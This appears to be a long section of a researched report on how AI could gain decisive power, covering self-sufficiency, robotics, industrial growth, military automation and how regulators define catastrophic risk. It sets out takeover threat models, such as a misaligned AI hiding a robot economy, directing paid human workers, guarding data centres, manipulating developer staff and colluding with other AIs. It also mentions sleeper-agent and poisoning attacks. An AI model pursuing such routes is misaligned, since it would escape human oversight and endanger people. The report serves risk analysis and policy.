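R is the rate of discovery, L is the amount of thinking and E is the amount of experimenting, each relative to today. The exponent a measures how much thinking matters, and Cotra sets it at 0.5 for AI research. With a at 0.5 and no extra experimenting, a thousand times as much thinking would make discoveries come about 32 times as fast. In a science where a was 0.2, they would come only about four times as fast.

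Nobody knows the right exponent for most sciences, and the formula may not hold for such large changes. It underestimates progress if better thinkers choose much better experiments, and overestimates it on questions that only a measurement can settle.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI research could speed up enormously on its existing computers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that better software alone will cause such an acceleration within about three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low.

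### Whether theory could replace the laboratory

Even an enormous acceleration in software might leave laboratories and factories as they are. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, asks how many times faster fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would progress if AI, rather than humans, did all the intellectual work.

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first become vastly more intelligent while physical technology hardly changed. Within months or even days, it would then produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. Others think progress won't become that rapid until AI has also automated chip factories and power stations, which would spread the change over years. Cotra suspects most sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly.

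Whether a lead in AI gives a country a decisive strategic advantage depends heavily on which view is right. A six-month lead could produce weapons centuries ahead of its rivals' under the first view, but under the last it might produce only slightly better versions of what everyone already has.

Theory has sometimes replaced experiments. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, which could take months or years for a single protein. But AlphaFold had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that people had worked out in laboratories over several decades. An AI could probably repeat this wherever people have already collected plenty of data about similar problems, but no such data exists for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

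The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for a decisive technology. In August 1945, the United States used one of its two designs without a full test because its physicists were confident that it would work. The project still needed a large industrial effort. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of them building or running the plants that made the bomb material. A superintelligence might find a design that needed far less industry, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Nobody can rule that out, but the evidence from mathematics has little bearing on it, because a weapon, unlike a proof, still has to be built after someone has checked the reasoning.

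Laboratories may also be where people would have the best chance of noticing what an AI was doing. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out that some technologies may not advance faster until there is much more equipment for running experiments. An AI could design that equipment, but it would have to get somebody to build it.

### AI that could survive without people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone for this kind of dependence in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI would be *self-sufficient* if AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. This takes more than intelligence. An AI that knew how to run a power station would not be self-sufficient if people still did all the maintenance and the site had no robots.

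At first, the surviving systems would need robots to keep them switched on by repairing the power lines, the cooling equipment and the robots themselves. For a while, they could run more copies by using their existing chips more efficiently. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power stations. To keep growing for centuries, they would also have to find substitutes for whatever ran out.

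An AI that wanted to kill everyone and survive would need to reach this point first. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the same argument. It adds that an AI would be exposed while building ordinary robots, because people would see the work and could attack it.

The funding organisation Coefficient Giving goes further and argues that any lasting takeover requires self-sufficiency, since an AI that harmed the people who maintained it would undermine its own survival. It attributes this argument to Cotra, but her claim is narrower. She thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, and some empires lasted for centuries. Dependence would therefore give an AI a strong reason to keep people alive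 and working, but not to leave them in charge.

It also would not protect people from an AI that misjudged its position or did not care whether it survived. It may also matter whether AI becomes able to take over before it becomes self-sufficient. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Almost nobody expects self-sufficient AI that soon, so a takeover in that period would have to rely on human workers.

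### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, agree on what self-sufficient AI would be but disagree greatly about when it will arrive. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

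Lee's pessimism comes largely from writing about robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunch around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, and he knows of no major breakthrough the robots needed, but they are still not everywhere. Once a humanoid robot has all the necessary abilities, he expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to get to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

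Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If so, an AI that could control them well might find tens of thousands already built, with production rising every year. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply just the right amount of force. Human bodies also heal, and with food and rest they can work for decades. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying.

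Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these jobs because demand for chips is so high. She also expects AI to become much better at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error.

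Lee's thought experiment is a good argument against a scenario in which an AI kills everyone suddenly and then tries to work out how to make chips. It is weaker against a scenario in which the AI waits, since the AI could spend years working alongside the experts and recording what they do. Cotra assumes that companies will do much of this work for the AI. In her newsletter, she predicts that once AI can run the whole chain of production, the AI industry will adopt it within a couple of years.

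Cotra may be underestimating how much of AI's supply chain lies outside the AI industry. A chipmaker has a strong reason to automate its own factory, but much less reason to automate a quartz mine or the firm that makes its valves. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because this would be cheaper than building a robot that could do everything. People would then remain essential even in a highly automated economy. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots rose very quickly, since that would mean companies had found a use for machines that could do the work still left to people.

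Both accept that AI might be able to do without ordinary robots. It might instead direct laboratory research that led to tiny machines able to copy themselves, somewhat as bacteria do. Lee thinks this could take decades to develop. Their disagreement about this route is again about how far intelligence can replace experiments.

### How an industrial explosion would unfold

Self-sufficient AI might be only a small part of the world economy at first. An *industrial explosion*, meaning very fast growth once robots and factories can build more robots and factories, could make it a large one. Forethought expects this to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly, because an AI company can run millions of copies of a new system at once, whereas a perfect robot design would take years to turn into millions of robots. It describes three stages:

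1. *AI-directed human labour.* Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives them constant advice. Forethought guesses that individual workers might become twice as productive and better organisation might triple output. Office workers who moved into manual jobs could double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.
2. *Robot factories.* Robots gradually take over from the workers and build more robots. Their number might at first double about once a year.
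3. *Nanotechnology.* Very small machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

The evidence gets weaker at each stage. For the third stage, Forethought relies mainly on the fact that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This suggests that such machines are physically possible, but not that anyone could design them.

The evidence for the second stage is better. Binder uses the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder adds the robots and chips that would replace human workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Output would double about once a year. Allowing for construction time lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

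According to Binder, the real economy grows much more slowly than 2017 methods would allow because nobody builds a factory without workers to staff it. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If factories could make the workers too, nearly all output could go into growth. An economy that kept half its output for people would still double every 20 months.

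Forethought gets a similar answer from a simpler calculation. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about 48 percent of their physical capital. If all of that had gone into new capital, their stock would have doubled in about two years, and Forethought thinks that working around the clock under better management could shorten this to about one year. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Binder was one of the people who suggested this method to Forethought.

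A doubling every year sounds overwhelming, but a lot depends on where it starts. Suppose that a robot economy is one thousandth the size of today's economy. Since

2^10 = 1,024

it needs about ten doublings to match it, or ten years at one doubling a year. After seven years it would still be only about an eighth as large. If each doubling took two years, it would need 20 years. Robots should also get cheaper as companies make more of them. Forethought thinks their growth rate might itself double after every one to five doublings. If it did so after every three, the ten doublings would take

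3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 ≈ 5.4 years.

An AI building such an economy in secret would have to hide it for much of that time. It would do better to let people build it openly for profit, because the existing economy could then supply the first robots and factories. In Binder's model of this public route, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year. People would have several years to see what was happening, but they would also have a strong financial reason not to stop it. An AI could become dangerous without matching the whole economy, since weapons factories are only a small part of it.

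Binder assumes that AI can already do any job a person can do remotely, and argues that it could also operate robots. If one task in 20 still needed people, he thinks the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people from all the other tasks could move into that one. This argument works if the remaining tasks need little training and are in places people can easily reach. Lee objects that these tasks are scattered, so a spare worker in Ohio is not much help to a mine in Chile that needs somebody for the last 1 percent of the work.

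### What robots could do in 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged how well robots could do 14 tasks without human control, using the best robot for each task.

| How far robots had got by February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Established commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting cables or the seabed underwater |
| Limited use outside the laboratory | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
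| Fairly reliable in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Only parts of the task attempted | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Three of the four tasks in real use mainly involve moving around, which is easier because a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm. Thousands of driverless trucks already haul loads in remote mines for the same reason. Robots are much worse at handling objects, especially in places not set up for them. Most are also 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, so Rivière and Denain are more concerned that most robots have shown a skill only with the objects and in the rooms they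 trained on. For example, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence could unlock a door, but nobody had shown that it could unlock a different one.

Household robots have improved much faster than some experts expected. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, some of which he thought might take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months. Holson tells Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. He is still cautious because the same robot might fail with a different sock on a different table. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots fail at about 88 percent of household tasks.

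Whether better AI would fix this depends on what limits robots now. Coefficient Giving notes that the largest models for handling objects are trained with only about 1 percent of the computing power used for leading AI models in other areas. Data seems to be scarcer than computing power, since people often have to guide a robot through a task hundreds of times before it learns. General AI models are starting to help. Anthropic finds that newer language models are better at noticing when a robot arm's control software is about to make a mistake. Their supervision still makes results slightly worse on tasks the software can do alone, but the strongest models improve results on some harder tasks.

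None of the 14 tasks involves repairing a power line or replacing a worn part in another robot, though an AI without people would need to make such repairs constantly. The closest task is probably connecting cables inside a computer, and no robot had attempted it in full. Repair is particularly hard to automate because every breakdown is different and the broken part is often hard to reach. These findings make it very unlikely that the AI systems of 2026 could have survived without people, but they do not refute Cotra's forecast, since ten years is a long time at the current rate of progress.

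### People in place of robots

Until robots can do the physical work an AI needs, it could have people do it. Cotra asks Lee about an AI population that relies on a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee agrees that AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks the AIs would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes those people would not put up with it. Cotra thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough if robots did nearly everything else.

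Some people would help an AI willingly. Coefficient Giving describes cases in which people became convinced that a chatbot was sentient, grew attached to it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. An AI could probably find a few such helpers for an errand, but it could not count on them having technical skills such as electrical engineering.

Payment would work on a much larger scale, and a misaligned AI would not need to deceive most of the workers individually. The people who run power stations and chip factories already keep AI going for wages. If the misaligned AI secretly gained control of their employers, their jobs might not change at all. But once they found out, they could refuse to work.

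The Dutch railway strike of 1944 suggests how much such a refusal might achieve. Railway workers had kept the trains running for more than four years of German occupation. That September, about 30,000 of them went on strike after their government in exile asked them to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run the military trains and stopped food shipments to the western cities for several weeks, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people. The occupiers had depended on Dutch workers, but they had enough replacements for the trains they needed most, and they could make the strikers' families suffer.

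An AI with some robots might be in a similar position. Power workers who shut down the whole grid would also cut off hospitals and homes, including their own. They could disconnect only the data centres, which would hurt people much less, but the AI would have a reason to guard those connections. Whether it could guard them would depend on who controlled the soldiers or armed drones nearby.

Cotra would like somebody to work out how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, and to track that number over time. She guesses that these systems need tens of millions of people today. A single number could be misleading, though, because chips can work for several years. An AI that only had to keep its existing computers running until its robots were ready could manage for a while without miners or chipmakers, but it would need power workers every day.

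## Whether armed forces will hand control to AI

Whether armed force would decide the outcome depends heavily on how much control armed forces give to AI. An AI that already commanded a country's weapons could turn them on their owners, whereas one that only advised officers would have to mislead those officers. By late 2026, armed forces widely used AI to choose targets, but people still carried out nearly all the attacks.

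### Targets, drones and pilots

The American military relied on AI for targeting during the 2026 war with Iran. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir command software that ran Anthropic's Claude. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American commanders used it to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an intelligence official who says that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler thinks this has made air strikes much faster without bringing strategic success or changing how America fights.

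The Pentagon wants to go much further. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy for an "AI-first" force that would use AI for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Under it, the department must adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI, as Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. But the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

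Human pilots steer most of the millions of drones that Russia and Ukraine build each year, by watching video from the drone's camera. AI mainly helps with the last part of the flight. If jamming cuts the link to the pilot, a guidance module that costs about $300 can keep the drone heading for the target the pilot chose. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Every drone still needs at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. However, both armies have a strong reason to remove the pilot once the technology is good enough, because an enemy could no longer keep a drone from its target by jamming its link to the pilot.

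Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes Israel's Harpy, which circles an area until it detects an active air defence radar, then crashes into it. In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine after homing in on the propane tanks at a petrol station. The *New York Times* described the drone as fully autonomous, but Sparrow is doubtful because people had chosen the kind of target, the petrol station and when to launch.

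*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists other systems that use AI for targeting or coordination on land, at sea and in the air. Such weapons can easily kill the wrong people, but most would be of little use in a takeover because they attack particular kinds of target in places that people have selected. To take over, an AI would need to be able to direct many weapons at targets it chose itself, and there is no public evidence that any armed force has given a system that authority.

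### The false report about a Chinese ship

AI can cause people to use force without controlling any weapons itself. In the spring of 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed this on CNN on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence:

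1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
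5. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

Accounts differ on who found the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credits officials, as Schuler does, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. Nobody has explained publicly how the mistake was found. The military may have been lucky that somebody happened to be suspicious, or it may have a routine check that would probably catch the next mistake too.

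Bad intelligence caused conflicts long before AI. In August 1964, the US Navy reported a second attack on its ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, which almost certainly never happened, and Congress responded by authorising force in Vietnam. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, tells Keating that some analysts have always failed to mention how uncertain their information is. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from. With the Chinese ship, AI produced both the mistake and the professional-looking document that made people believe it.

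An enemy could try to cause such mistakes on purpose. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how attackers might corrupt a model's training data, feed it false sensor readings or turn it into a sleeper agent. A misaligned AI that summarised intelligence for commanders would not have to break in. But false information is much more useful for starting a fight than for gaining lasting control, because people would still decide how to respond and would probably check the AI's work more carefully after discovering one false report. The incident is therefore good evidence that AI could contribute to an accidental war, but weak evidence that it could take over an army.

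### Why the handover could be slow

Most American military equipment is offline, so an AI could control it only if the military replaced it first. Steckler notes that this would mean replacing thousands of combat aircraft and tanks and hundreds of warships, in a force with more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad.

The US military often takes decades to replace old equipment. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 but was still flying it in the 2020s.

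These examples show how long old equipment can stay in use, but armies may adopt new equipment much faster than they retire the old. The army that still had horses also created an armoured force in 1940 and had 16 armoured divisions by the end of the war. An AI that controlled the newest and most powerful part of a force might not need the rest.

In a Carnegie study, Steckler divides the obstacles into eight groups and considers which would disappear in a total war against an equal opponent such as China.

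| Obstacle | Example | Likely effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Object-recognition models that fit on a drone perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Culture | The Army spent about a decade pairing helicopters with Shadow drones, which some units left at home | Resistance would continue at first and then give way |
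| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years and delivered hundreds | Decisions would become much faster |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Most opposition would soon disappear |
| Industry | American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Production would rise, but some shortages would last for years |
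| Testing | An unmanned Navy helicopter first flew in 2013 but could not begin operations until 2019 | Tests would be shorter, but commanders would still want basic reliability |
| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI software update | Training and coordination would remain difficult |
| Oversight | Pilots have waited anywhere from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Some approvals would be faster, but people would probably keep the final say |

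Ukraine, which is fighting for survival, has cut the time it takes to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Even the United States sometimes moves quickly. A small company won a contract for a cheap attack drone in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

Steckler expects that technical limits may leave the military with large numbers of cheap drones flown by people and far fewer large autonomous aircraft, which can carry better sensors and computers. That smaller autonomous force could still be very powerful. Software also spreads more easily than aircraft, as Maven's rapid growth suggests. Steckler gives convincing evidence that the United States won't give AI control of most of its weapons within a few years, but the evidence is less convincing for the next 20 years or for a major war.

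War itself may be a more lasting obstacle. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions that may not exist in war. Enemies also try to deceive machines. Some US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. But soldiers face uncertainty and deception too, so an army might still prefer AI that made serious mistakes if it made fewer than people did.

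### Competition and fewer people to compromise

Armed forces might gradually give AI a great deal of control without anyone deciding to. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for Forethought, that they will automate to get more capability at lower cost. Machines do not get tired or freeze under fire. Once one country has automated, its rivals may feel forced to do the same. Scharre says in his interview with Rodriguez that the most dramatic change will be in how armed forces command and coordinate, more than in the drones themselves. A swarm could attack from several directions at once and react to the enemy faster than any human headquarters.

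Torges is concerned about how AI would change the chain of command. An order such as "take this island" passes down through many officers, who turn it into thousands of smaller orders. These officers can refuse illegal orders, as Forethought's report on coups emphasises, but they can also question senseless orders or delay reckless ones. If AI systems that always obeyed replaced them, a mistaken order would be carried out as easily as a criminal one.

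Armed forces have begun handing control to AI at the bottom of the chain of command. The US Air Force is developing drones that will fly alongside a crewed fighter and follow its pilot's directions, doing the job of human wingmen, who could have refused an order. The next step is a lead drone that receives an order to suppress the air defences in an area and works out what every other drone should do. AI could then take over higher levels of command until one person commanded the whole force through it.

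The danger grows long before that point. Suppose that a force has 64 equal battalions, organised into 16 brigades and four divisions under one commander. Somebody who wants to control half of it has to win over

- 32 battalion commanders, if people command at every level and each battalion can refuse orders
- 8 brigade commanders, if obedient AI replaces the battalion commanders
- 2 division commanders, if AI also replaces the brigade commanders
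- 1 person, if AI replaces everyone below the top.

Replacing one layer of officers reduces the number of people by three-quarters. The example understates the protection a human army provides, because the soldiers in each battalion can also refuse. So even if Steckler is right that complete automation is far away, Torges could still be right that the risk will rise much earlier.

Torges warns of misaligned AI, of leaders planning an AI-enabled coup, and of foreign enemies who could hack the systems that control large parts of the force. But a few people and systems are easier to guard closely than thousands, and countries with nuclear weapons have had to learn how to do this.

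### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from the way countries control nuclear weapons:

- *Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic codes show who sent an order, and engineers protect the systems that carry it.
- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one commander or system can reach, and avoids a weakness that every part shares. For example, a country could use AI from different developers in different parts of its force.
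- *Soundness of command* provides a check on the people at the top. A second person or institution might have to agree before the force can act, or those lower down might be able to refuse on narrow grounds, such as that the order is illegal.

Commanders have good reasons to want the first two, which protect their control from hackers and misaligned systems. But soundness of command limits what commanders themselves can do, and they would usually have to agree to it. Codes would not stop a president from ordering a coup, because the order would be genuine.

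The United States, for example, protects its nuclear launch orders elaborately, but the president has authority over nuclear operations, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains. No other official has to agree to a launch, though officers can refuse an illegal order.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that governments will resist outside limits. Anthropic wanted to stop the military from using its models for fully autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the department to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. A government that rejects such restrictions will probably not be eager to buy weapons that refuse illegal orders, although a contract clause is different from a weapon's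 design, and there are reasonable objections to letting a private company make such decisions. A legislature might have to require weapons that refuse illegal orders, since legislators control the budget and do not command the troops.

Containment may also be harder than Torges suggests. Armed forces connect their systems because units that share information fight better, so separating the systems would make those forces less effective. Separate systems would also offer little protection if they cooperated against their owners, and Cotra fears that even the AI systems of rival armies might do so. Still, an AI that had to persuade several others to join it would run a greater risk of discovery than one that controlled everything.

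### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls this wording deliberately loose, because "appropriate" could mean many things. The directive does not require a person to approve every target. It is a department policy, so the government can change it without asking Congress, and it set a deadline of September 2026 for updating it. The law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has repeatedly called for a ban on weapons that can kill people without human control.

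In 2024, the American and Chinese governments jointly stated that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a useful sign that they agree, but it is not a treaty and provides no way to check that either country keeps to it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision made by people. People may well keep giving the order, but the information they act on could still come from AI. If a country plans to launch its missiles before an enemy's missiles land, its leader may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

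### Why a human approver may not be enough

People who want a human in charge of nuclear decisions often have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computer system reported incoming American missiles, and he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He knew the system was new and unproven, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles it had reported. The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship had less reason for doubt, because it apparently looked like any other intelligence report.

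People also tend to trust automated systems too much and miss problems the systems do not flag, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three people. Kane and Chaudhry write that the batteries worked largely automatically and that their operators had learned to trust them as a result.

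Human approval can become almost meaningless when people have too many decisions to review. *+972 Magazine* found that an Israeli system called Lavender marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at about 10 percent, which would mean roughly 3,700 mistakes. Reviewers spent only about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

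Maven's figures show how large the problem could become. If one person had to approve 5,000 targets in 24 hours, the time available for each would be

86,400 seconds / 5,000 ≈ 17 seconds

without any breaks. Half an hour of review for each target would take 2,500 hours, or about 208 people working 12-hour shifts. The American military has enough people to do that. Whether approval is a real check therefore depends partly on how many qualified people commanders assign to it, and on whether those people have information that did not come from the same AI.

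Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong. In a 2024 test, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven has changed a lot since then, but Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether it is now as accurate as the analysts. Hegseth cut the staff of the department's main testing office by at least half in 2025.

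On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating reports that outdated data in the targeting system was probably to blame. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence points to wider failures in American targeting, such as disconnected databases, rather than a specific AI error. If they are right, the person approving the strike would have needed better information, which a rule requiring human approval could not provide.

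In all these failures, the target looked plausible. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong warehouse after 20 seconds would almost certainly notice an order to bomb the country's own parliament. Human approval is therefore a much better safeguard against an open coup or takeover than against ordinary mistakes or a war that begins with false intelligence. An attacker could try to make the target look legitimate, perhaps by persuading the officer that rebels had seized the building, but would have to deceive everyone who had to approve the attack.

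## Which pathways to address first

Lawmakers and AI companies have already had to decide which dangers matter most, because they must define catastrophic risks before anyone can check a model for them. They largely agree that weapons and hacking are among these dangers, but they disagree about persuasion and pay little attention to the possibility that people could lose control slowly.

### What the rules count as catastrophic

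In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It applies to "frontier" models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, gives the definition. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

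- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight, either by carrying out a cyberattack or by doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements on "systemic" risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code sets no minimum number of deaths for these four risks. Signatories must also consider a longer list of other dangers and decide which of them their model creates.

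OpenAI uses different thresholds for harm in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy, covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, so it uses figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion along with the four European categories. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage would count as catastrophic under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but that is about a hundredth of the economic loss that counts as severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*.

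Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one part on people misusing AI and another on AI research and misalignment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with policies of this kind, including Anthropic, which calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. All of these documents cover biological weapons, and the table compares the other risks they cover.

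| Rule or policy | Main dangers besides weapons of mass destruction | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; escape from control | Not listed, though theft by deception counts |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Cyberattacks; loss of control | Companies must always assess it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Hacking; AI that improves itself | Removed in 2025 |
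| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; loss of control | Listed, but without thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Hacking; AI that does AI research; AI that can hide what it is doing | Has its own capability level, under misuse |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 version | AI that does AI research, with hacking under study | No threshold |

### The disagreement about persuasion

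When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it would address persuasion outside the framework, through measures including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that the revision as a whole divided safety experts. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were concerned.

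OpenAI gives a danger its closest attention only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, the harm must be severe, and tests must be able to measure the relevant AI ability. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and its effects must be either immediate or infeasible to undo. Persuasion fits the last two conditions badly, since propagandists did not need AI and voters can change their minds.

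OpenAI gives a more practical reason in its newer document. It thinks companies can often deal with manipulation better by watching how people use a model after release than by testing it beforehand. This makes sense for propaganda, because its effect depends on whether people pay attention to it. Google DeepMind seems more optimistic about testing. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a representative who said the company had developed new evaluations of manipulation, some with human participants.

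Monitoring after release would come too late if a model manipulated the staff who were deciding whether to release it. The EU code covers attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. OpenAI took its manipulation category from this code, but its examples all concern elections and public opinion. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so it focuses on people who use AI to manipulate others. These priorities seem backwards if the concern is takeover, because a model can reach its developer's staff much more easily than it can reach voters.

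OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers part of this danger in a second list, which names abilities that need more research. One is carrying out a long plan without human direction, including tricking people when the plan requires it.

### What the definitions leave out

Gradual disempowerment does not fit California's definition, because it would not happen in a single incident and might not kill anyone. It doesn't really fit "loss of control" either. In the European and OpenAI documents, the term means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. People could lose their influence over the economy and the government even if every model remained easy to shut down.

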